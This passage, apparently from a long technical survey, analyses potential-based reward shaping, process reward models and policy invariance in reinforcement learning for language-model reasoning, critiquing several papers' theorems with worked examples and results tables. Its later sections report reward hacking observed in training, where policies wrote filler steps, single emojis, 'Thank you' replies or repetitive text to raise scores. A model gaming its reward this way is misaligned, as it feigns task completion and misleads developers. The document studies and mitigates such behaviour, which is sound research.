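r(s, a) + V^π(s′) − V^π(s) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s, a).

The shaped reward for each step is the step's advantage. Its average over the policy's choices is zero in every state, so the rewards after a step add nothing to that step's expected return. An algorithm can therefore weight each step's gradient by that step's reward alone, which keeps the expected gradient correct and reduces noise. RUDDER's optimal redistribution also makes the expected sum of later rewards zero.

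A PRM trained on sampled continuations estimates the value of the policy that generated them. After some updates, the policy being trained differs from that one, so the potential is out of date. If the potential acts as a baseline, this only adds noise, but it can bias an update that uses each step's reward alone.

### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a second policy, which they call the prover and write as μ. The prover continues from the states before and after a step, and the change in its success rate is the step's advantage A^μ(s, a). The update gives each step the weight

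Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where α sets the strength of the process reward.

The prover μ has to differ from the base policy π, which is the policy in training. If μ = π, the weight equals V^π(s) + (1 + α)A^π(s, a). V^π(s) is a baseline, so the expected update is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + α, and the process reward adds no new information.

A separate prover can help when the base policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the base policy reaches the answer 2% of the time after a useful substitution and 1% of the time without it. If a prover succeeds 60% of the time with the substitution and 20% without it, the benefit of the substitution is much easier to detect. A prover that always succeeds would not help, because its success rate would not depend on the step. Setlur and colleagues show that even provers weaker than the base policy can help, provided that they distinguish between steps and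 are not too misaligned with the base policy.

How the algorithm uses the prover's advantages determines whether it preserves the optimum. If it summed them over the whole response, they would telescope to R(y) − V^μ(prompt), where R(y) is the outcome. The total reward would be (1 + α)R(y) minus a constant. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policies would stay the same, and the choice of prover would affect only the noise.

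The weight above includes the prover's advantage for only the current step. The omitted later advantages have an expected sum of V^π(s′) − V^μ(s′), where both values include the final outcome. This sum depends on the chosen step, so omitting it can change which step the update favours. Suppose the policy can start a solution with step a or step b. After a, the policy succeeds 50% of the time and the prover 20%. After b, the policy succeeds 40% of the time and the prover 80%. The prover's success rate at the prompt is 50%, and α = 1.

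| First step | Q^π | Prover's advantage for this step | Expected sum of later prover advantages | Weight with this step's advantage only | Weight with all advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The sum over all steps favours a, the better choice for the current policy, but the current step's advantage alone favours b, as it would for any α above about 0.17. Favouring b can be an improvement, because the prover's success shows that b has a good continuation, which the policy may learn. If the policy cannot learn it, training settles on a first step that succeeds 40% of the time instead of 50%.

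Process advantage verifiers thus lie outside the invariance guarantee, and what makes the prover useful is the same thing that takes them outside it.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models on mathematics problems. Compared with an outcome reward model, process advantage verifiers made online reinforcement learning 6 times as sample-efficient. In test-time search, where a verifier selects among candidate solutions, they raised accuracy by more than 8% and were 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The results date from 2024, when there was little evidence that PRMs helped in online reinforcement learning. The sample-efficiency figure doesn't count the continuations needed to train the verifier.

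### Log-ratios as exact shaping at the optimum

The log-ratio of an implicit PRM has a closer connection to the 1999 theorem. In the four-response example, the log-ratios of the optimal policy π* equalled the original reward plus a difference of optimal values. This follows from the formula for π* in *From r to Q\**,

β log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* and V* are optimal values that include the penalty. Taking action a earns the reward r, incurs the penalty relative to π₀ and leads to s′. The future penalty for a itself depends on the policy's probability for a, and the paper handles this by moving that part into an entropy term, which leaves

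Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π₀(a | s) + V*(s′).

Inserting this into the first equation and moving the term with π₀ to the left gives

β log[π*(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The potential here is V*, which is zero at the end of the response, so the log-ratios sum to R(y) − V*(prompt). Replacing the outcome reward with these log-ratios preserves the optimum.

A trained PRM is not exactly π*, but its log-ratios still sum to

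R_φ(y) = β log[π_φ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

Unlike attention weights, they split this total among the tokens so that each token's score depends only on the token and its prefix. Reward-to-go is therefore a valid weight for the objective R_φ. However, R_φ preserves the penalised optimum only if R_φ(y) − R(y) is the same for all responses to a prompt.

Suppose the developers train R_φ as a classifier's logit, so that σ(R_φ(y)) is the predicted probability that y is correct. A response with a predicted probability of 0.95 gets a total reward of 2.94, while one with 0.99 gets 4.60. If both are correct, an answer-checking program gives each a reward of 1, but the log-ratios reward the policy more for the response the classifier is more sure of. The log-ratios can also rank a wrong response above a correct one.

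Using a different β introduces another error. If π_φ is optimal for a penalty coefficient β₁ but the program multiplies its log-ratios by β₂, they sum to (β₂/β₁)[R(y) − V*(prompt)]. The ranking of responses stays the same, but with a KL penalty the optimal policy changes, as it would if the reward were doubled.

Even a perfect match has an odd consequence. Suppose the log-ratios are the only reward, and training penalises divergence from the same reference model with the same β. Each token then earns

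β log[π_φ(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] − β log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] = β log[π_φ(a | s)/π(a | s)].

The expected total is −β times the KL divergence of π from π_φ, so the total is largest when π = π_φ. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy to copy the reward model.

Zhong and colleagues proposed reinforced token optimisation (RTO) in 2024. RTO first trains a model on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to people's choices without a separate reward model. It then gives the DPO model's log-ratios to PPO as token rewards. If the DPO model were optimal, this would be equivalent to adding V* to PPO's critic. But a fully trained policy could differ from the DPO model only if RTO also changed the penalty's strength or added another reward. For instance, halving the penalty would square each ratio π_φ(y | x)/π₀(y | x) in the optimal policy, before normalisation.

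### PRIME and a reward model that keeps changing

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) updates an implicit PRM during reinforcement learning. After the policy samples a batch of responses, a program checks the answers, and the PRM learns from the results. PRIME then combines the PRM's token rewards with the outcome reward to update the policy. Because the PRM keeps learning from the policy's current responses, it is harder to exploit than a frozen one.

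The guarantee for changing potentials does not cover these updates. A changing potential with a terminal value of zero alters only the baseline. An update to an implicit PRM alters R_φ, so it can change which of two finished responses has the larger total. A short correct response might receive more reward than a long one in one batch and less in the next. The outcome reward limits the effect of these differences but does not cancel them. Even if the PRM were exact at every update, adding its log-ratios to the outcome reward would count the outcome twice.

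Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. PRIME then raised the fine-tuned model's average score on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. The effect of the dense rewards is clearer from a comparison with outcome rewards alone, in which PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the training steps and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

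This comparison does not show whether the gain comes from better credit assignment or from the changed objective. A third run could test this by giving each response the same total R_φ, but all at its last token. If that run learned as fast as PRIME, the gain would not come from spreading the reward over the tokens.

These results are from early 2025, when the leading reasoning models still relied mainly on outcome rewards. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at selecting solutions but have a less clear advantage in online reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards sometimes do better there, possibly because step labels are scarce and the resulting scores are noisy.

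### A thinking reward with a non-zero final score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the guarantee for a reward based on the quality of a model's reasoning. They had a language model compare pairs of reasoning traces for efficiency and soundness, both in the overall structure and in individual steps. They used only traces that led to correct answers, and trained a thinking reward model on 103,000 such comparisons. Its score r_t enters the reward as

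r = r_v × [1 − α + α σ(r_t)],

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α = 0.2. A correct response thus earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on its reasoning, while a wrong response earns nothing.

Their Theorem 5.1 states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as r_v alone. Two correct responses to one prompt are enough for a counterexample. If σ(r_t) is 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second, they earn 0.98 and 0.86. A policy that writes either response is optimal under r_v, but only a policy that always writes the first can be optimal under the new reward.

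The proof defines the potential of a prefix as its thinking score if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. Correctness depends on tokens not yet written, so this potential is not a function of the prefix, which is also the problem in the proof for attention weights. The formal version of the theorem leaves out the dependence on correctness, but the potential still doesn't end at zero. With γ = 1 and a score of zero for the prompt, the paper's telescoping sum reduces to the thinking score of the finished response, which differs between responses.

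That remainder is also the whole bonus, because Zhang and colleagues train with GRPO and give each response a single total reward. If they had set the final potential to zero, the thinking scores would have cancelled, and every update would have been the same as with r_v alone.

Every correct response gets a higher reward than every wrong one. Without a KL penalty, a policy that is optimal for the new reward is therefore also optimal for r_v, as long as it can write a correct response to every prompt. If the network has limited capacity, a less accurate policy can still get a higher average reward. A policy that is right 85% of the time with σ(r_t) = 0.1 averages 0.697, while one that is right 75% of the time with σ(r_t) = 0.9 averages 0.735. With a KL penalty, the bonus also changes the relative probabilities of correct responses in the optimal policy. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of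 0.12 between two correct responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 11.

The paper's second theorem bounds the improvement from one update. According to the paper's discussion of this theorem, the thinking reward biases learning towards better reasoning among correct responses. That aim is sensible but incompatible with leaving the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The thinking reward improved accuracy in all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained. The table gives averages over five science and general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. ReasonFlux is an existing PRM that they used in the same formula.

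| Policy model | Benchmarks | Correctness only | ReasonFlux | Thinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Science and general | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
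| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 49 hours on four GPUs, compared with 44 hours using the correctness reward alone. A likely reason for the gains is that the thinking reward varies among correct responses, so the policy can learn even from groups in which every answer is right.

### The conditions for a length potential

In the Length Value Model paper, Zhang and colleagues are more careful about the theorem's conditions. They require the potential to be frozen and to end at zero, and they also require the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the return.

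The condition on the discount factor is easy to break here, because the paper also writes the length model's own discount factor as γ. With n tokens left, an accurate prediction is −(1 − γⁿ). Suppose a developer uses this γ in the shaping reward, while the return is undiscounted, as is usual for language models. A token that reduces the remaining length from n to n − 1 then earns

−γ(1 − γⁿ⁻¹) + (1 − γⁿ) = 1 − γ.

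With γ = 0.99, each such token earns 0.01. A 500-token response that runs to its predicted length gains 5 points, and a 100-token one gains 1. The shaping reward would therefore favour longer responses, although the potential was meant to reward progress towards the end. Using the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward avoids this.

### Rewards from a proof checker

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses potential-based shaping to explain its step rewards but claims no guarantee. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs, which consist of commands called tactics. It can locate the first tactic that fails, so training needs neither human labels nor a learned process reward model.

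Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average outcome from each score and add the result to the GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token, which usually names the proof strategy.

Their ideal potential is the probability that a partial proof will become a valid proof. It rises as a sound proof progresses and falls to zero at the first error, because under their rule no later step can repair an error. They call this a "normative model" for the shape of a good step reward, and state that it does not prove that their procedure preserves the optimal policy.

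The caution is justified. Kim and Yun also show that the scores of any single proof can be written as differences of a potential by starting from zero at the end and working backwards, but this gives a different potential for each proof. The theorem statement gets a potential of −10 in an accepted proof with ten tactics, and 0.35 in a rejected proof with three sound tactics followed by two that count as failed. The scores sum to 10 in the first proof and −0.35 in the second, which violates the constant-sum condition. A long accepted proof also has a larger sum than a short one.

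The algorithm does not add up the scores, though, so a long proof's return is not this sum. Kim and Yun report that the average proof length stayed stable. They also tried a version that sums the tactic rewards from each step onward, but found it unstable and less accurate.

Most of the tactic reward repeats the outcome reward. A tactic's score is the proof's outcome minus a penalty of 0, 0.05 or 0.1, and the group average is then subtracted from that score. If one of four proofs succeeds, the average is 0.25, so a sound tactic in a rejected proof gets −0.30 and a failing one gets −0.35. Adding the GRPO advantage of −0.58 gives weights of −0.88 and −0.93, so the location of the error makes little difference to the update.

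An ablation measures how much that location matters by scoring every tactic in a rejected proof −0.1, so the rewards don't show which tactic failed. The table shows the percentage of theorems that a 7-billion-parameter prover, trained on 10,000 problems, proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
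|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Same score for all tactics in a rejected proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Tactic rewards summed from each step onward | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

On MiniF2F, the version without error locations keeps most or all of the gain over outcome rewards, so much of that gain may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, the full method does better by about one point. These differences are small, given reported standard deviations of up to 1 point.

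Kim and Yun's failure case shows the limit of rewarding steps for correctness. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model substituted specific numbers into the given equation nine times, then called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which cannot handle the problem's unknown function. Lean accepted every substitution, so only the last tactic received the larger penalty, although the whole approach had little chance of success. An accurate estimate of the chance of completing the proof would have stayed low throughout.

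## Which kinds of reward hacking shaping can prevent

Lean accepted all nine useless substitutions in Kim and Yun's failed proof. If an algorithm summed a reward for every accepted step, a model could raise its total by writing more such steps, whether or not they led to a proof. Exact shaping prevents this kind of reward hacking, but a model can still exploit a fault in the outcome reward, because exact shaping preserves the optimum of any outcome reward, including a faulty one.

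The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common symptoms of reward hacking in reasoning models, including reasoning without solving the problem, writing too few steps or steps that are too short, repeating meaningless text, and reaching a right answer through wrong logic. A program that checks only the final answer still rewards right answers reached through wrong logic. The other symptoms have all appeared in experiments that rewarded individual steps.

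### Faults in the step scores and faults in the outcome reward

Suppose a PRM gives every plausible-looking step a score of 0.9, and training adds these scores to an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer. Ten filler steps followed by a wrong answer earn 9.0, while three good steps and a right answer earn 3.7. Each additional filler step adds another 0.9.

Exact shaping uses the same scores as a potential, which is set to zero at the prompt and at the end of the response. In both responses, the first step then adds 0.9 to the reward, later steps add nothing, and ending the response subtracts 0.9. These additions sum to zero, so the wrong response has a total reward of 0 and the right one a total of 1, however much filler the model writes. The right response is therefore optimal, but early in training a misleading potential can still favour filler if the algorithm relies heavily on an untrained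 critic.

Exact shaping does not correct errors in the outcome reward. In the earlier example, where the reward model scores a fluent wrong answer above a plain correct one, the wrong answer still scores higher after shaping. If the potential predicts the reward model's scores well, the policy may even learn to give the wrong answer sooner.

The two faults look different in a training log. When a model exploits step scores, the total reward rises while the outcome reward stalls or falls, so a developer who records the two separately can notice the problem. When a model exploits the outcome reward, both rise, and only an independent evaluation reveals the problem.

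### Filler steps and the Clip and Delta remedies

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the filler problem when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, using a correctness reward combined with PRM scores. To label a step for their main PRMs, they sampled eight continuations from it and counted the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. This rule tends to label filler as correct, because a step that adds nothing usually leaves the problem as solvable as before.

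The policy learned to write many short steps, some only a single word or emoji. In one response, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, and near the end an emoji scored 0.20 and the word "nothing" scored 0.13. Because even these low scores are positive, every extra step increased the response's return, which reached 146.42. After one epoch, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%.

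Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. Let ρₖ be the PRM's score after step k of a response with K steps. The first remedy, Clip, chooses a threshold η and sets

reward for step k = min(ρₖ − η, 0).

Steps that score above η earn nothing and weaker steps lose reward, so filler can no longer raise the total. But the sum of these penalties differs between responses, which violates the constant-sum condition and can even rank a wrong answer above a right one. In these experiments, a right answer earned 5 points. With η = 0.8, a correct solution loses 5.6 points if the PRM scores each of its eight steps at 0.1. It ends at −0.6, below a wrong solution whose steps all score above 0.8.

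The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the score of the following step:

reward for step k = ρₖ − ρₖ₊₁ if k < K − 1, ρₖ if k = K − 1, and 0 if k = K.

Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 receive rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0. These rewards sum to 0.9, the score of the first step. Gao and colleagues prove that the sum equals the first step's score for every response of more than one step, and they value this because it bounds the total. However, the first step is part of the response, so its score varies between responses. A response whose first step scores 0.9 gets 0.6 more total reward than one whose first step scores 0.3, so the constant-sum condition fails again.

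Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the subtraction reversed. Shaping would reward step k with ρₖ − ρₖ₋₁, where ρₖ₋₁ is the score of the prefix before that step. Delta's formula matches the action-dependent advice of Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, with Φ(s, a) = −ρ. That scheme is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the agent adds the advice back when it chooses an action, which Delta does not do.

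The omission matters because PPO uses reward-to-go. Under Delta, the reward-to-go from any step except the last is ρₖ plus the correctness reward, while the last step gets the correctness reward alone. Suppose the correctness reward is 5, and a model can either finish now with the right answer or first write a filler step with a score of 0.9. Both choices give the same total reward, but the reward-to-go is 5.9 for the filler step and 5 for finishing, so the update still favours adding the filler step. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive.

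The combination also had the highest accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent, after five epochs unless noted.

| Reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correctness only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Correctness and PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
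| Correctness and Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Clip and Delta both stopped the collapse, but neither improved accuracy much over the correctness reward alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points relative to that baseline and raised accuracy with random sampling by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

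### Crediting only the worst step

Filler increases the reward because training adds up the step scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the sum with the minimum. Its method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise the expected score of the worst step in a response, which filler cannot raise. Developers already use this minimum when they choose among finished solutions with a PRM.

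If the worst step has score m, every step up to and including it gets a reward-to-go of m, and every later step gets 0. PURE approximates this by multiplying each score rᵢ by the weight exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T). At the T = 0.1 used in training, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. For example, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted score is 0.199 for the middle step and about 0.003 for the other two combined.

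Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wrong solution from training that has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Their PRM gives good steps positive scores and faulty ones negative scores. When they summed the scores, the first planning step had a reward-to-go of 2.54, so the update made planning more likely and calculating less likely. A model trained this way can learn to plan without solving the problem. When they used the minimum instead of the sum, every step had a negative reward-to-go, and the first faulty step had the lowest, −0.32.

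Training on summed scores collapsed at step 25 with or without a correctness reward. PURE remained stable for much longer. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of each run's best checkpoint on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Correctness only | Step scores only | Step scores, with correctness on a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
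| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

PURE needed about 30% as many training steps as the correctness reward to reach the same accuracy on one of these benchmarks. The best result, 53.3, is 5 points higher than the result of training on correctness alone, but a single benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those points, so the gain is less reliable than it looks.

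Cheng and colleagues do not claim policy invariance, and PURE does not have it. The worst score differs between responses, so adding it to the outcome reward changes the optimum. Without an outcome reward, the best response is one in which no step gets a low PRM score. An extra step can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so very short responses are safe. All runs that used only step scores ended with such responses. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the PRM reward rose from about training step 270 while correctness fell sharply, as the policy learned to answer "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to return nothing. These responses got high PRM scores because the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

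The min-form reward-to-go can also favour a worse step. Suppose the earlier steps have a minimum score of 0.5, and the model can finish with a step scored 0.8 or one scored 0.2. The better step leaves the minimum at 0.5 but gets a reward-to-go of 0, because the worst step came earlier. The weaker step becomes the new minimum and gets 0.2, so the update favours it. If the weaker step had a negative score, the update would favour the better step. Rewarding each step with the change in the running minimum would give the better step 0 and the weaker step −0.3. These rewards still sum to the minimum score of the whole response, and each depends only on the text so far.

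### Corrections that restore the ranking by correctness

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose two corrections to PRM rewards and claim that both preserve the optimal policy. The first adapts an earlier method called Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM. It subtracts from each step reward Fₜ the average step reward of the same response:

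F′ₜ = Fₜ − (F₁ + … + F_K)/K.

The corrected rewards sum to zero for every response, so GRM meets the constant-sum condition. The claim about the optimum is therefore correct, with or without a KL penalty.

The second correction is a version of Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, or ADOPS. Let U(s) be the PRM reward that a response collects from state s to its end, and U_max(s) the largest PRM reward that the agent has obtained from s, or zero if that is negative. ADOPS adds

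- max(0, U_max(s) − U(s)) if the final answer is right
- min(0, 1 + U_max(s) − U(s) − ε) if it is wrong, where ε is a small positive number.

The first rule raises a correct response to the highest PRM reward on record. The second keeps a wrong response from outscoring a correct one when the wrong response collects far more PRM reward than that record. The table applies all the remedies to three responses, with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer, η = 0.8 for Clip and a potential of zero at the prompt. The ADOPS row applies the correction at the prompt, where the largest PRM reward is the filler response's 9.0.

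| Total reward | Right, steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Right, steps score 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | Wrong, ten filler steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome plus PRM scores | 3.7 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Outcome plus Clip | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outcome plus Delta | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Outcome plus minimum score | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Outcome plus GRM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Outcome plus ADOPS | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Outcome plus exact shaping | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

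Every remedy ranks both right responses above this filler response, but only those in the last three rows rank the two right responses equally. ADOPS does so even though its added rewards don't sum to a constant, since they depend on whether the answer is right. It preserves the best responses for a given outcome reward but not the ranking of policies. For example, a short wrong response with three steps scored 0.9 gets 2.7. A policy that is right 40% of the time and otherwise writes the ten filler steps averages 9.4, while one that is right 60% of the time and otherwise writes the short wrong response averages 7.1. A network that can represent only these two policies should therefore learn the less accurate one. A KL penalty would also change the optimum, because the gaps between right and wrong responses are no longer 1.

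To test the corrections, Forbes and colleagues used VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 multiple-choice prompts from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each prompt, they identified the responses with the highest total reward. A wrong response among these is a false positive, and a correct response not among them is a false negative.

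| Reward | False positives | False negatives | Right, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome plus PRM labels | 3.2% | 44.8% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| GRM and ADOPS (same figures for both) | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

With the original reward, 30% of the responses with the highest total are wrong, so the model has an incentive to hack. The 44.8% figure for false negatives is weaker evidence of this incentive, because a correct response also counts as a false negative when another correct response has more good steps. Preferring that other response does not make the model less accurate.

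Delta's 13.5% of false positives may overstate how often it fails. Delta's total reward for a response is the label of the first step, plus 1 if the answer is right. A wrong response can therefore beat a right one only if the right one opens with a poor step. This seldom happens, since only 0.6% are false negatives. Many of the false positives probably come from prompts with no right response in the dataset, where a wrong response with a good first step ranks first.

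Forbes and colleagues relabelled a fixed set of responses and trained no policy, so the zeros for GRM and ADOPS are not evidence about training. Both corrections guarantee by construction that right responses outscore wrong ones. GRM's zeros follow arithmetically because its total is always the outcome reward.

GRM's average is known only once the response is complete, so the correction to each step depends on later tokens, which biases reward-to-go. Suppose a model has written three good steps that score 0.5 each and can finish with the right answer, for a reward-to-go of 1. It could instead write twenty filler steps that score 0.9 each and finish with a wrong answer. The average score would then be 0.848, so each filler step would receive 0.9 minus 0.848, or about 0.052, and the twenty together would receive 1.04. The filler therefore has the higher reward-to-go, although the total reward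 is 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one. The matching loss of 1.04 falls on the three good steps, which the model wrote before it made this choice. Forbes and colleagues present their version as more general than the earlier GRM because it drops one of the conditions that kept corrections independent of the future, but with reward-to-go the correction is safe only under such a condition.

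If the algorithm instead assigns every token the response's total reward, GRM's corrections cancel out and the PRM has no effect. Exact shaping with the PRM score as the potential avoids both problems, because each reward depends only on the text written so far.

### Bounding the reward model's score

None of these corrections helps if the outcome reward is wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they doubled the step scores in a run where a program also checked some answers. At training step 361, the program began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses a reward of zero did not help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

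In RLHF, where the outcome reward comes from a reward model, one can weaken the incentive to pursue extreme scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this with a method called Preference As Reward, or PAR. Here "shaping" means transforming the outcome score, not adding a difference of potentials. If r is the score of the policy's response and r₀ the score of a response to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning, the new reward is

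σ(r − r₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))).

PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate, under the Bradley–Terry model, of the probability that a person prefers the new response to a reference response. PAR can average this estimate over several reference responses. The reward lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest where training starts, and flattens as scores grow. Raising a response's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 points increases the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 8 points adds only 0.018.

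PAR deliberately changes the objective. Its transformation always increases with r, so the response with the highest score for a prompt still gets the highest reward. If the reward model overrates that response, a policy trained to the optimum without a KL penalty will still produce it. PAR changes how strongly training pushes towards that response relative to the penalty. At β = 0.005, the value in Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the optimal policy favours a response that scores 8 points above the reference over one that scores 4 points above it by a factor of about 34, on top of their probability ratio in the reference model. With the raw scores, that factor would be e⁸⁰⁰.

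PAR also discourages risky policies. A policy that always scores 2 points above the reference gets an average PAR reward of 0.88. One that scores 8 points above the reference half the time and 2 points below it otherwise gets only 0.56, even though its average lead is 3 points.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other ways of handling the reward by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch. With the raw score, the reward kept rising while a judge preferred a shrinking share of the model's responses to those of the starting model. The table shows this share on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, for methods that transform the score.

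| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log of a shifted sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

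Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded and grow quickly before it flattens. The table only partly supports this. Clipping also limits the reward, but its limits move with the running mean, and it failed completely. Rescaling to between 0 and 1 does not flatten high scores, yet it performed almost as well as PAR. Rescaling probably did well in part because dividing by the full range shrinks the reward more than dividing by the standard deviation does, which gives the KL penalty more weight. In a separate test, raising the penalty's coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate.

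A theorem in the paper bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)². These runs used γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million, so it does little to explain why training was stable. A better explanation is that the critic no longer has to predict very large rewards. In further runs on conversation data, PAR prevented the decline under PPO with Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic, and with Qwen3-4B-Base, where the raw score caused no collapse.

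Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. PAR mainly keeps quality high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training before quality declines.

### A learned shaping function that acts as a second reward model

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims both a better reward and an unchanged optimum. His method, MeRLa, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks before reinforcement learning starts. The network takes representations of the prompt x and the finished response y from a frozen language model and returns a number Φ(x, y). Training then uses the reward

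R(x, y) + αΦ(x, y), with α = 0.3.

Chu's Theorem 1 states that the optimal policy stays the same if Φ(x, y) is a sum of token-level differences γφ(next prefix) − φ(prefix). For text, every Φ again meets this condition, because φ can be zero for every unfinished prefix and Φ(x, y)/γ for the finished response. The last state is the response, which the policy chooses, so the policy can affect the sum. This contradicts the proof, which rules out any such effect on the grounds that the sum depends only on the first and last states.

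The optimum would stay the same for every outcome reward only if Φ had the same value for all responses to a prompt. Chu's training objective works against this. One term rewards the network for separating preferred responses from rejected ones, and a value shared by both would cancel out of that term. Another term encourages the total rewards to spread out. A third, the "conservation loss", penalises the distance between Φ and the nearest sum of token-level differences. Chu concedes that the guarantee is exact only when this loss is zero, but a network with zero loss can still change the optimum, so the final loss of 0.0034 does not show invariance.

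The reported results are also evidence against invariance. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, adding Φ to GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 53.4%. Each response got one total reward, so a Φ that met the constant-sum condition would have cancelled within every group and left the updates unchanged. If the gains are real, they come from a change in the objective. MeRLa is in effect a second reward model, which may correct some of the first model's errors and can add its own. The theorem therefore does not support Chu's further claim that the method cannot reduce expected performance.

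### A flawed checker next to an exact one

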